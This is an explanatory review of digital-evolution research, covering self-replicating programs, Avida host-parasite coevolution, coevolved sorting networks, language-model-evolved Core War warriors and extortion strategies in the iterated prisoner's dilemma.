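Stringmol is a simulated chemistry in which the molecules are short programs. Two programs bind where their sequences match well enough, then run code from one or both. Each simulation starts with programs that can copy their partners. Copying sometimes introduces errors. Programs also decay at random, so a population that stops copying itself disappears. Stepney and Hickinbotham (2021), in *What is a Parasite?*, describe experiments in which the programs live on a grid, react only with adjacent programs and place their offspring in free neighbouring cells.

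In well-mixed populations of this kind, parasites were expected to drive hosts to copy ever faster, sometimes until parasites took over and everything died. On the grid, some runs went extinct early. In the others, spatial patterns prevented extinction, and the survivors copied more slowly while their populations grew. Copying fast is therefore not always the best strategy in a population with spatial structure.

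Evolution in Stringmol also made parasites harder to define. At first, the researchers could label each program as a replicator, a parasite or something else. A program was a parasite if its partner copied it but it never copied its partner. Later, some programs were parasites with one partner and replicators with another. Stepney and Hickinbotham therefore began to classify reactions, and then whole networks of reactions, instead of individual programs.

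### Replicators from random programs

All these models start with a working replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead starts with random programs and lets them interact. In the main version, called BFF, the programs are 64 bytes long. The system repeatedly joins two at random, runs them as a single program that can rewrite itself, and splits the result in half. Self-replicating programs eventually emerged and took over, although nothing in the system rewarded copying.

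The 2024 experiments detected replicators only once they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that detects them as soon as they appear. It checks whether a program can copy itself through five rounds with random partners. When programs interacted, the first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million had been tested. Drawing every byte at random took 29 million, but drawing working instructions half the time took only 450,000. So replicators need interaction to spread, but it isn't an especially good way to find them.

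The same team at Google also gave such programs tasks in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026). They started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a simple microprocessor, divided them into 32 groups, and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. Programs that calculated it correctly for three test inputs were more likely to interact with another program, but they still had to copy themselves using their own code.

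The first successful replicators used pairs of instructions, each of which loaded two bytes and wrote them into the neighbouring program's memory. Copying all 32 bytes took sixteen pairs, which filled the program. As these replicators spread, they overwrote programs that could solve tasks, and the number of tasks solved fell. Replicators built around a single block-copy instruction then took over. These needed as few as four bytes, which left room for other code, and the number of tasks solved recovered and then exceeded its earlier level.

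The compact replicators also took over when the researchers removed the tasks, though more slowly. They survived mutations better, since a random change was less likely to hit the few bytes that did the copying. When the researchers disabled the block-copy instruction and its closest relatives, a more complicated copying loop evolved. It consistently replaced the first replicators when there were tasks, but hadn't finished doing so after ten million rounds without them.

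The first replicators described by Cicala and colleagues were competitors of the task solvers. They took memory from the solvers but copied themselves with their own code and gained nothing from the solvers' work, so the term "parasites" would fit poorly, and Cicala and colleagues don't use it for them. Every program also had the same fixed length, so, unlike in Koonin's model, dropping code didn't make copying faster.

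Carrying copying code still hurt performance. When the researchers built copying into the system and left all 32 bytes free for calculation, the average success rate on quadratic polynomials rose from roughly 50–60% of runs to more than 96%. On cubic polynomials it rose from 4–7% to 21–31%. But built-in copying also removed copying errors, which probably accounts for part of the gain.

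## Avida: parasites that made their hosts more complex

In the Google experiments, the first self-copying programs crowded out programs that could solve tasks. Self-copying programs in Avida also benefit from solving tasks, but parasites there led their hosts to solve harder tasks. Avida builds on Tierra's design and gives researchers much more control over the environment. According to the review *Symbiosis in Digital Evolution* (2021), this helped the field move from observing whatever evolved to running controlled experiments.

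*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) compared 50 Avida populations that evolved with parasites to 50 that evolved without them.

### Hosts, functions and infection

An Avida host must collect a resource by computing any of nine logic functions before it can reproduce. Its instruction set includes only one logic operation, NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1, so programs have to build the other functions from it. NOT takes one NAND operation, AND two and OR three. The hardest function, EQU, outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal. It takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program for it needs nearly 20 instructions that work together exactly. The researchers measured complexity by the minimum number of NAND operations required.

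Hosts earned the same resource for computing any of the nine functions, so they received no extra reward for a harder one. Each population started with a single host that could compute only NOT.

Parasites in Avida are programs that run inside a host. A parasite can infect a host only if the two compute at least one function in common, though their code for it may be completely different. The parasite then takes 80% of the host's processor time to run and copy itself, so the host needs about five times as long to reproduce. A host can escape by switching to a function that the parasite can't compute, but it must compute some function to reproduce.

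In *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity*, Zaman, Devangam and Ofria (2011) compare this rule to the way some viruses infect bacteria. These viruses attach to a surface molecule that the bacteria need to take in food.

The experimenters put these parasites into Avida, whereas Tierra's parasites evolved from hosts. In the 2014 experiment, they added 400 parasites that could compute only NOT to each population after 2,000 updates. An update is the time in which the average host executes 30 instructions. Hosts in Avida can't evolve into parasites, nor parasites into hosts, as Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) note in *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*. The experiment therefore tests how parasites affect hosts, but not how parasites arise. Avida's parasites also harm their hosts more directly than Tierra's first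 parasites, which used only their hosts' code.

### Why an arms race doesn't explain the result

After 500,000 updates, EQU had evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Average complexity also rose much faster and further with parasites.

Host complexity rose a little even without parasites. The first hosts already computed one of the two simplest functions, and a host that computed nothing couldn't reproduce, so random changes could make the hosts' functions more complex but not less. An earlier Avida study by Richard Lenski and colleagues produced EQU in 23 of 50 populations without parasites, but only by giving larger rewards for harder functions. Populations with parasites did nearly as well without those rewards.

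The hosts' greater complexity is hard to explain as an arms race like the one in which cheetahs and gazelles may have driven each other to run faster. A faster gazelle is safer from every cheetah, but a host that computes EQU is no safer than one that computes NOT if the parasites around it can compute EQU. Hosts could escape the original parasites by switching from NOT to NAND, which is just as simple, and then switch back once the parasites had followed them.

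They did usually begin this way. The first new function to evolve was nearly always NAND, and its average complexity across the populations was only 1.10. If hosts and parasites had kept alternating between NOT and NAND, they would have resembled the rock-paper-scissors learner that responds only to its latest opponent. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) found a related pattern among digital predators and prey, which moved through different strategies of similar complexity.

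### How a parasite population keeps a memory

Zaman and colleagues propose that the hosts couldn't revert to earlier forms because the parasites could still infect those forms. A parasite that gains NAND without losing NOT can infect hosts that use either function. Over time, individual parasites often evolved to compute four or five functions, while most hosts computed only one. A host needs only one function to collect its resource, and each additional function exposes it to more parasites, whereas each additional function gives a parasite more potential hosts.

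The researchers call this a population-genetic memory. The parasite population retains functions that were useful against past hosts, even though no individual parasite records those hosts. A host that returns to an old function is therefore likely to meet parasites that can still infect it. To escape, it needs a function that few parasites can compute. Simple functions usually evolve first, so the remaining ones tend to be complex.

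To check this, the researchers calculated what share of the parasites could not infect a host that computed only NOT, only NAND, and so on for each of the nine functions. As the populations evolved, the best protection shifted markedly towards the more complex functions.

The effect is similar to fictitious play, in which a player responds to the whole history of an opponent's moves. Engineers have since deliberately stored past opponents to train programs, but in Avida the store arose through selection.

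Parasites that can infect several kinds of host have an advantage only while several kinds exist. Parasites help to maintain that variety, because a type of host that becomes common is a larger target. In the 2011 experiments, parasites raised host diversity by 1.78 on the Shannon index, which measures both the number of types and how evenly the population is divided among them. This is equivalent to about six times as many equally common types. Even after the researchers switched off mutation for the second half of the run, the difference was equivalent to about three times as many. These results come from dozens of populations, so they are stronger evidence than Ray's single pair of runs in Tierra.

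The 2014 family trees also show that host diversity lasted longer in populations with parasites. In those populations, the most recent common ancestor of all the surviving hosts typically lived 3% of the way through the run, so several lineages had coexisted almost from the beginning. Without parasites, this ancestor typically lived 70% of the way through.

### Testing the memory explanation

To remove the memory, the researchers replaced the evolving populations with a series of single mutants. They generated mutants of a host until they found some that could resist the current parasite, and picked one of these at random. Then they looked for a mutant parasite that could infect the new host, and repeated the process for 50 rounds. A parasite in this design has to infect only the latest host, so it gains little or nothing by keeping its old functions.

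The hosts' complexity ended up statistically indistinguishable from that of hosts that had evolved without parasites. The memory explanation predicts this, but the design also removed competition among hosts and every other effect of living in a population. Fifty rounds of selecting single mutants also isn't the same amount of evolution as 500,000 updates, which is nearly 8,000 generations at the first host's rate of reproduction.

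Other tests kept the parasites' diversity but stopped them from evolving in response to the hosts. In one, the researchers froze the set of parasites present halfway through each original run. Whenever a parasite reproduced, the system gave its offspring a randomly chosen genome from that set. New hosts, starting again from NOT, evolved more complexity than hosts without parasites, but less than hosts whose parasites could evolve.

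To test whether hosts did better against a changing set of parasites, the researchers replayed the history of each parasite population, replacing the genomes every 1,000 updates to match the original run. The new hosts faced the same sequence of parasites, but the parasites couldn't adapt to them. Again, the hosts became more complex than those without parasites but less complex than those in the original experiment.

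Zaman and colleagues conclude that the memory works only while the parasite population keeps adapting to its hosts. If hosts find a function that few of the frozen parasites can compute, they can keep using it, whereas evolving parasites could adapt to attack hosts that use it.

The replay result is harder to interpret because 30 host populations drove their parasites extinct, compared with 12 in the original experiment. Those populations spent the rest of the run without parasites, which probably explains part of the shortfall. Extinction is a less likely explanation for the result with frozen parasites, which died out in only three of 49 runs.

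Fixed parasites may be more effective in other systems. In Seoane and Solé's guessing model, simple, unchanging parasites readily led to more complex hosts.

The researchers also tested whether the hosts would stay complex after losing their parasites. They repeated the original runs with the same random seeds and removed all the parasites halfway through. These hosts ended up much less complex than hosts that kept their parasites, but more complex than hosts that had never had any. Complex functions take more instructions and can slow reproduction, so hosts that no longer need them for protection may do better with simpler ones.

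In a final experiment, the hosts and parasites started out able to compute only EQU. Complexity fell quickly at first, because hosts could escape the parasites by switching to simpler functions. As the hosts ran out of easy escapes, average complexity levelled off at around 3 or higher, well above the level without parasites. Populations seemed to approach the same level whether they started with the simplest function or the hardest. The hosts' early switch to simpler functions is further evidence against a simple arms race.

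### Hosts that could change faster

Parasites also affected how easily hosts could evolve further. The researchers took the most common host from the end of each run and tested every possible change to a single instruction. Mutations that replaced one function with another, without changing the total number of functions, were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them.

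A host under attack benefits from being able to replace one function with another in a single step. If it gains the new function before losing the old one, its current parasites can still infect it in the meantime. If it loses the old function first, it can't reproduce. Selection doesn't directly reward the ability to switch, but lineages that can switch in one step are more likely to survive.

Hosts that evolved with parasites usually computed harder functions, which might itself have made switching easier. The researchers therefore compared pairs of hosts that computed exactly the same functions, one evolved with parasites and one without. The difference in how easily they switched was still significant.

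Such programs can also evolve without parasites. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, evolved Avida programs without parasites in an environment that alternated between two sets of rewards and penalties. They examined more than three million one- and two-mutation variants of each population's most common program. When the environment switched about every 30 generations, a median of roughly 45,800 variants were perfectly adapted to the other set of rewards. In a constant environment, the median was one. Switching at the same rate among 64 randomly chosen environments produced no significant increase. The programs became better at changing in ways that had repeatedly been useful, and random switching gave them no such pattern to adapt to.

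### Replications and limits

Kelley, Hillary and colleagues (2026), in *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, repeated the main comparison in a different system, Symbulation. EQU evolved in 16 of 50 populations with parasites, while no population without them evolved anything more complex than NOT. The hosts with parasites also went through fewer generations, so extra time to evolve doesn't explain their greater complexity. Hosts with helpful partners, which gave them processor time, also never got beyond NOT.

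This replication also changes the explanation slightly. Each program in Symbulation could use only one type of function during its life, so individual parasites couldn't become generalists as they had in Avida. *Saved by the Symbiont* (Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) used the same restriction and suggests that the memory was spread across the population, with different parasites retaining different functions.

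Parasites made hosts more likely to die during periodic episodes of stress. When stress was frequent, hosts evolved the most complex functions significantly more often if parasites made the episodes dangerous. When stress was infrequent and parasites raised the risk of death to only 50%, they had no significant effect on complexity. In control runs where similar numbers of hosts were killed at random, no population evolved any of the three hardest functions, which suggests that deaths had to depend on which function a host used in order to increase complexity.

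Johnson and colleagues also observed hosts alternating between complex and simple functions. In one population, hosts repeatedly began to lose XOR, one of the harder functions. Each time, more of them died during stress, and XOR became common again. When hosts escaped parasites by switching to complex functions, the parasites often went back to NOT and NAND, which made those functions dangerous for any host that returned to them.

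Parasites matter less for the evolution of complexity if harder functions already bring larger rewards. When Kelley and colleagues set the rewards this way, every population without parasites evolved at least one function of complexity 4. Parasites died out in 36 of 50 populations, because hosts that evolved a harder function escaped infection, gained larger rewards, and took over before the parasites could adapt.

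In a larger version of the Avida experiment, parasites again made their hosts more complex, but they didn't always make them more diverse. Acosta and Zaman, in *Ecological Opportunity and Necessity* (2022), varied the number of functions from 4 to 20 and divided the same total supply among 1, 4, 10 or 20 different resources. With 20 functions available, hosts with parasites computed harder functions on average than hosts without them, at every number of resources. But parasites increased host diversity only when there was one resource. They made no difference to it when there were four, and reduced it when there were 10 or 20. Parasites also shrank the host populations and left some of the resources unused.

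*Environmental change makes robust ecological networks fragile* (Strona and Lafferty, 2016) found that parasites in 100 Avida communities with widely varying settings tended to specialise on hosts that were unlikely to die out. Hosts at greater risk of extinction had parasites that could also infect a wider range of other hosts.

Strona and colleagues released parasites from earlier in a community's history into its later stages. Most soon disappeared, but 3.1% left descendants for at least 50,000 updates, compared with 5.4% of the lineages already there. Some later hosts were evidently still vulnerable to these old parasites, or had become vulnerable again. In communities where the old parasites lasted that long, host diversity soon after their release was 4% lower on average than in matching communities without them, and 32% lower in the worst case.

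## Sorting networks and Core War: programs evolved against opponents

Daniel Hillis, who worked for the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines, added parasites to a population to get better designs, more than twenty years before Avida's researchers did so to study evolution. He evolved sorting networks in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990).

A sorting network sorts a list by comparing pairs of positions in a fixed order and swapping the items if they are out of order. Four numbers take five comparisons: positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, then 2 and 3. Shorter networks give faster sorting programs and simpler switching circuits, so researchers competed to find them. For sixteen numbers, a 1962 design used 65 comparisons, and its inventors conjectured that nobody could do better. Other researchers got down to 63 in 1964, then to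 62 and 60 in 1969. The 60-comparison network was still the best known in 1990.

### Test cases that evolve

Hillis evolved 65,536 networks on a grid, where each bred with its neighbours. They all began with the 32 comparisons that most of the best designs share, so evolution had to find only the rest. Each network carried two versions of its instructions. It made one comparison where the versions agreed and both where they differed, so it could have from 60 to 120 comparisons in total.

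A network's score was the share of test lists it sorted correctly. A network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s can sort any list, but sixteen positions allow 65,536 such lists, so Hillis used a sample.

The best network that evolved this way had 65 comparisons, no better than the 1962 design. Hillis identified two problems. The population settled on a few decent designs that any small change made worse. And after the first few generations, nearly every surviving network sorted nearly every test list, so good and mediocre networks got nearly the same scores.

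He then added a second population to the grid. Each member was a set of 10 to 20 test lists and scored a point for each list that the network at the same location failed to sort. If a flawed design spread, lists that exposed the flaw spread too, and the design lost its advantage. The best network to evolve against these lists had 61 comparisons, one more than the record. Runs without the second population tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with it showed no sign of getting stuck even after tens of thousands. Each generation also took less computing, since a few hard tests were enough.

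Hillis reported the best network from each method, not averages over repeated runs. He also tried varying the test lists over time or across the grid without evolving them, but gave no results for these versions. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement from 65 to 61 came from evolving the tests and how much from simply varying them.

Hillis called the test lists parasites, but unlike the parasites in Tierra, they took nothing from the networks. They scored by finding the networks' weaknesses, which makes them more like exploiters. Later researchers kept his terms, calling the problem solvers hosts and the problem setters parasites.

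### How these contests go wrong

Disengagement happens when one side wins every time, so neither side improves. Cartlidge and Bullock demonstrated this in *Caring versus Sharing* with two populations of 25 strings, each 100 bits long. When two strings met, the one with more 1s won. Mutation favoured the parasites, because a mutated bit had a 75% chance of becoming a 1 in parasites but only a 50% chance in hosts.

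Suppose every parasite has at least 70 ones and no host has more than 60. Every parasite then beats every host it meets, so a host with 60 ones is no more likely to reproduce than one with 45. Without selection, both populations drift to the levels that mutation alone produces, about 75 ones for parasites and 50 for hosts. In a typical run, the populations stayed disengaged for about 250 generations, until a lucky set of mutations closed the gap. Sorting networks face a similar imbalance, because at the start it's much easier to find a list that is hard to sort than a network that can sort it.

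Populations can also forget. If the parasites stop including a certain kind of list, a mutation that ruins a network's ability to sort such lists does no immediate harm and may spread. Networks with the mutation then fail if those lists return. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004) illustrates a related problem with tennis. Players whose opponents react slowly do well by hitting the ball harder. Over many generations they might become very powerful but lose their agility, accuracy and stamina, so that any good all-round player would beat them.

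Cycling appeared in Cartlidge and Bullock's matching game. A host wins if its bits match the parasite's in at least 30 of the positions that count, which are usually those where the parasite has its more common bit. When most parasites have many 1s, hosts therefore gain by having more 1s themselves. The parasites then shift towards 0s, the hosts follow, and the parasites go back to 1s. Hosts with an even mix could match some parasites of both kinds, but the population kept swinging past that mix.

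These failures are hard to see in a graph of scores because each side's score depends on the other side. A rising host score may mean that the hosts improved or that the parasites got worse. Hillis could check his networks against every possible list of 0s and 1s, but most games have no such test. Cartlidge describes an alternative, introduced by Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller in 1995, in which the best member of each generation plays the best opponents from all earlier generations. If it beats all of them, the population has probably progressed. Alternating runs of wins and losses across those generations suggest a cycle.

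### Archives and shared points

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed several remedies in the 1990s. One was an archive of champions, which they called a hall of fame. After each generation, the system saves a copy of the best member. It then scores new candidates against both current opponents and a sample of the saved champions, so a candidate that has lost an old skill is likely to score worse. Avida's parasite populations evolved a similar memory, but an archive works even if the old types die out. However, each candidate has to play more games.

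Another remedy protects rare skills by changing how the system counts wins. Each parasite is worth one point, shared equally among all the hosts that beat it. If $B(h)$ is the set of parasites that host $h$ beats, and $n(p)$ is the number of hosts that beat parasite $p$, the host's score is

$$s(h)=\sum_{p\in B(h)}\frac{1}{n(p)}.$$

Suppose nine of ten hosts beat the same five parasites, while the tenth beats only a sixth parasite that has defeated everyone else. If each win earns one point, the nine hosts score 5 each and the tenth scores 1. With sharing, hosts that beat the same parasite split the point for it, so the nine get 5/9 of a point each and the tenth gets a full point, which makes its unusual skill likely to survive.

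Rosin and Belew also applied this idea to choosing opponents. Their method used the previous generation's results to choose a small set of parasites that together challenged every part of the host population, instead of picking parasites at random.

In the matching game, shared scoring stopped the cycling but split the hosts into two groups, one specialising in 1s and the other in 0s. Together they won about half their contests, but each host was extremely vulnerable to parasites that played the other half of the game. Researchers call this a mediocre stable state because neither population improves, although a better strategy exists. Shared scoring also can't restart selection among hosts that lose every contest, since they all still score zero.

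Cartlidge describes Pareto coevolution, a stricter way to preserve unusual skills. It removes a candidate only if another candidate does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. This makes useful skills hard to lose, but the comparisons take a lot of computation and the number of survivors can grow very large.

### Limits on how harmful a parasite may be

In *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), Cartlidge and Bullock took a different approach to disengagement. They suggested rewarding artificial parasites most when hosts still win some contests, much as a cold spreads better if its host stays active and meets people.

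Their later version in *Caring versus Sharing* first divides each parasite's number of wins by that of the most successful parasite, giving a relative win rate $x$ between 0 and 1. The parasite's reproductive score is then

$$f(x,\lambda)=\frac{2x}{\lambda}-\frac{x^2}{\lambda^2},$$

which is highest at $x=\lambda$. The setting $\lambda$ controls virulence, meaning how much harm the system encourages parasites to do:

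| Relative win rate $x$ | Score at $\lambda=1$ | Score at $\lambda=0.75$ | Score at $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

At $\lambda=1$, a parasite that wins more always scores higher, while at $\lambda=0.5$ the most successful parasite scores no better than one that never wins. The formula gives parasites different scores only if their win rates differ, so it helps prevent disengagement but can't end it once every parasite wins every time.

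In the contest to collect 1s, populations with $\lambda=0.75$ stayed engaged throughout a typical run, and both sides reached higher levels than mutation alone would have produced. The 2002 experiments also tested parasites with an even larger advantage, where mutation alone would have brought the parasites to 87.5 ones and the hosts to 50. These populations disengaged immediately and never recovered under ordinary scoring, but they stayed engaged in every run when virulence was limited.

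In the matching game, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 produced hosts that could handle both kinds of parasite. Combining this setting with shared scoring also produced such hosts. The hosts first split into specialists, then became generalists.

Cartlidge and Bullock also tried limited virulence on networks for sorting thirteen numbers, with 30 runs for each setting. Limiting virulence improved the average performance of the best networks when each population had 25 members, and helped less as the populations grew to 100. This fits their explanation, since a small population is more likely to lose every contest at once, but they considered the evidence only suggestive. Limiting virulence also gives hosts weaker opponents, so they can stop improving before they reach the best solution. They concluded that $\lambda$ should change during a run, but in 2003 they had no successful way to adjust it automatically.

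### Core War and the Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used an archive of champions and had a language model write the programs. The method is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep evolving just to hold their place among competitors that also evolve.

The programs compete in Core War, a game from 1984. Players write short programs called warriors, which share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns running one instruction at a time. Each cell holds an instruction that any warrior can run or overwrite, without the write protection that Tierra's programs had. A warrior can start extra processes, and it survives until all its processes are dead. A process dies if it runs an instruction called DAT, so one common strategy is to scatter DATs through memory. Other warriors make many copies of themselves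 or search for the enemy before attacking.

In a battle among $N$ warriors lasting $T$ steps, the survivors at each step share $N/T$ points equally. A warrior that kills its only opponent halfway through therefore finishes with 1.5 points to the opponent's 0.5. The method works as follows:

1. Start with one warrior.
2. Search for a new warrior that scores as highly as possible in a battle with all the earlier winners in the same memory.
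3. Freeze the best one, add it to the list of winners, and repeat.

This method makes all the past winners fight at once, whereas fictitious play averages over separate contests. The search is for a program that can beat them all, but it may not find one.

The search in step 2 uses MAP-Elites, which sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps only the best warrior in each cell. The system repeatedly picks a warrior from the grid and has GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, modify it. The new version goes into the cell that matches its behavior if that cell is empty or holds a worse warrior. A mediocre warrior with an unusual approach can therefore survive long enough to lead to something better. With a single cell for all warriors, performance fell significantly, especially in later rounds.

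The first experiment ran a single round, evolving one warrior against each of 294 human-written programs. For 96.3% of the human programs, at least one evolved warrior won or tied, but the average evolved warrior won or tied against only 27.9% of them. Most of the evolved warriors were exploiters, but they still did much better than warriors the model wrote without evolution, which beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average.

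The researchers then ran the method for many rounds from 96 different starting warriors. They varied $K$, the number of recent winners that each new warrior had to face. Raising $K$ from 1 to 10 reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the winners by 77%.

They also tested the winners in one-on-one battles against 317 human-written programs that they hadn't used as opponents during evolution. The average share of wins and ties rose over the rounds at every value of $K$. One of the strongest warriors beat 80% of the human programs and tied with another 4%.

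Warriors kept improving even when they faced only the latest winner ($K=1$). Every round's search still started with the code of all the earlier winners, so old techniques remained available for reuse after the old opponents were gone. This probably limited forgetting.

### Similar behaviour from different code

Over the rounds, warriors from the 96 runs also came to behave more alike, as measured by their scores against all 317 human programs. Their code stayed as varied as before, judging by a language model that turns text into a list of numbers and gives similar texts similar numbers. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the way eyes evolved separately in insects and mammals.

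The trend toward convergence was weak and appeared only across many combined runs. If it continued in the same way, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Some of the trend may follow from improvement alone, since two warriors that beat almost everyone will have similar scores however differently they fight. The measure of code similarity is indirect, but a simple statistical model using the numbers behind it explained about 46% of the variation in how well warriors did against the human programs.

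Warriors that started many processes tended to do best, presumably because an opponent has to stop every one of them. Among those with few processes, spreading across more memory helped. Some warriors also exploited the simulator, for example by producing extremely large integers, and the researchers had to modify it to handle these cases.

Only the newest warrior evolves in this method, while Hillis's networks and test lists evolved at the same time. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) let the two sides take turns, for example evolving cats against a fixed set of mice and then mice against a fixed set of cats. They choose each new set of opponents with a tournament that measures how well each candidate does against each earlier opponent, groups candidates with similar results, and keeps the best from each group. In three simple games,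 this produced better and more varied strategies than the original method, which chose opponents by how they behaved.

### An evaluator that changes with the programs

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, applied similar ideas to a competition in which two teams of three boats try to capture each other's flag. A language model rewrote whole strategy programs of 500 to 1,700 lines, starting from four written by people. The evaluator was a set of opponents, each with a weight that determined how much a result against it counted.

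Whenever the system found a new champion, it added it to the set of opponents and gave it a high weight. It also doubled the weight of the opponent that was hardest for the champion to beat. For example, if five opponents each have a weight of 0.2, the hardest one's weight rises to 0.4 and the others' weights drop to 0.15 each.

Choosing champions reliably took many games. Scores from three games per opponent were almost uncorrelated with scores from 20 to 40 games, so the system retested promising programs over 20 games per opponent.

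Li and colleagues compared their system, which changed its opponents during training, with ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which also evolve code with language models but kept the same opponents throughout. All three used DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 400 rounds of rewriting, with three runs each. ShinkaEvolve's programs won 78% of games against the opponents they had trained with, but only 34% against five new ones. Programs from Li and colleagues' system won 74% and 62% respectively. OpenEvolve's won 31% against the new opponents. Li and colleagues' system also played more games during training, so the three systems didn't use equal amounts of computing. One of its programs later came first in the competition's round-robin with real boats and third in simulation.

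How much the changing opponents contributed is less clear. The researchers removed each feature in turn, using a different language model and only one run per version. The overall score, which combines win rate and winning margin, fell from 0.52 to 0.45 without the added champions and to 0.42 without the extra weight on hard opponents. Both drops were smaller than the typical variation between runs of the complete system. Removing the retesting lowered the score to 0.39, which was worse than removing all three features. One possible reason is that without retesting, programs that had just been lucky joined the opponents as champions, and later programs trained to beat them.

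## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: extortion and collusion

Sorting networks and their test lists could succeed only at each other's expense, and so could the boats in capture the flag. Other interactions leave room for both sides to gain. The standard model of these is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect:

| Your move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
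|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 points each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| Defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 point each |

In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 point each, though they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they meet repeatedly, each can respond to what the other did earlier. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980.

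To keep profiting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, unlike in a zero-sum game, an exploiter has to leave its victim enough to make cooperation worthwhile. A player who always defects gets 5 points a round only while the other player cooperates, and an opponent that adapts will soon defect too.

### Forcing an unequal split

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can fix how the two sides divide the gains, whatever the opponent does.

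The players are X and Y, and each outcome lists X's move first, so CD means X cooperated and Y defected. Let $p_1,p_2,p_3,p_4$ be X's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. Let $v_1,v_2,v_3,v_4$ be the shares of rounds that end in each of these outcomes, in the same order, over a long game.

The original proof uses determinants, which is why researchers call these zero-determinant strategies. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simpler proof, which amounts to counting X's cooperative moves in two ways. X cooperates in a share $v_1+v_2$ of the rounds. In the long run, this must equal $p_1v_1+p_2v_2+p_3v_3+p_4v_4$, because each round's outcome determines how likely X is to cooperate in the next. Subtracting one from the other gives

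$$(p_1-1)v_1+(p_2-1)v_2+p_3v_3+p_4v_4=0,$$

and this holds for every strategy Y might use.

The players' average scores are $s_X=3v_1+5v_3+v_4$ and $s_Y=3v_1+5v_2+v_4$. Suppose X wants its gain over the mutual-defection score of 1 to be $\chi$ times Y's gain, so that $s_X-1=\chi(s_Y-1)$. Written in terms of the outcomes, this condition is

$$-2(\chi-1)v_1-(4\chi+1)v_2+(\chi+4)v_3=0.$$

X can guarantee it by making the coefficients in the first equation proportional to these. With a small positive number $\phi$ as the scale, X's probabilities are

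$$p_1=1-2\phi(\chi-1),\quad p_2=1-\phi(4\chi+1),\quad p_3=\phi(\chi+4),\quad p_4=0.$$

All four probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so $\phi$ can be at most $1/(4\chi+1)$. Press and Dyson's example uses $\chi=3$ and $\phi=1/26$, half the largest possible value. X then cooperates with probability 11/13 after CC, 1/2 after CD, 7/26 after DC and 0 after DD.

If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average and defects in the other 4. X's average is $(7\times3+4\times5)/11\approx3.73$ and Y's is $(7\times3)/11\approx1.91$. Y does worse than under mutual cooperation, but cooperating less would make things worse still:

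| How often Y cooperates, choosing at random | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

X gains little from a larger $\chi$. With $\chi=5$, the best scores are 3.94 for X and 1.59 for Y. As $\chi$ grows without limit, X's best score approaches 4.33 and Y's falls toward 1, which leaves Y no reason to cooperate. At the other extreme, $\chi=1$ and $\phi=1/5$ give tit-for-tat, which keeps the two scores equal.

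Press and Dyson simulated a game in which Y repeatedly made small changes to its strategy, each of which raised its own score, while X kept the same extortionate strategy, with $\chi=5$. In all ten runs they plotted, Y ended up at its best score of 1.59 and X at 3.94. Press and Dyson also proved that a longer memory doesn't help Y in such a contest.

Y's only alternative is to refuse by defecting. This lowers both scores, so it makes sense only if X might respond by offering a fairer split. Experiments with people support this reasoning. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier laboratory test in which people cooperated only half as often with extortionate computer strategies as with generous ones, so generosity earned more. In the later version of the paper, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion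 earned more when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. By the end, more than half of the extortionate strategies averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

### Why extortioners rarely take over

An extortioner does badly against another extortioner. If both players use the example strategy, each one's gain over 1 must be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero. Neither player ever cooperates after a round in which both defected, so once both defect, they defect in every later round. Starting from mutual cooperation, they take about seven rounds on average to reach the first mutual defection.

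Extortioners can still spread among players who always cooperate. A lone extortioner averages 3.73, while the cooperators get 3 from each other. But as extortioners multiply, they meet each other more often, and they get only 1 from those meetings. In a large population with random pairing, the two types do equally well when extortioners make up 4/9 of the players. Tierra's parasites faced a similar limit, since they failed to reproduce once hosts became scarce.

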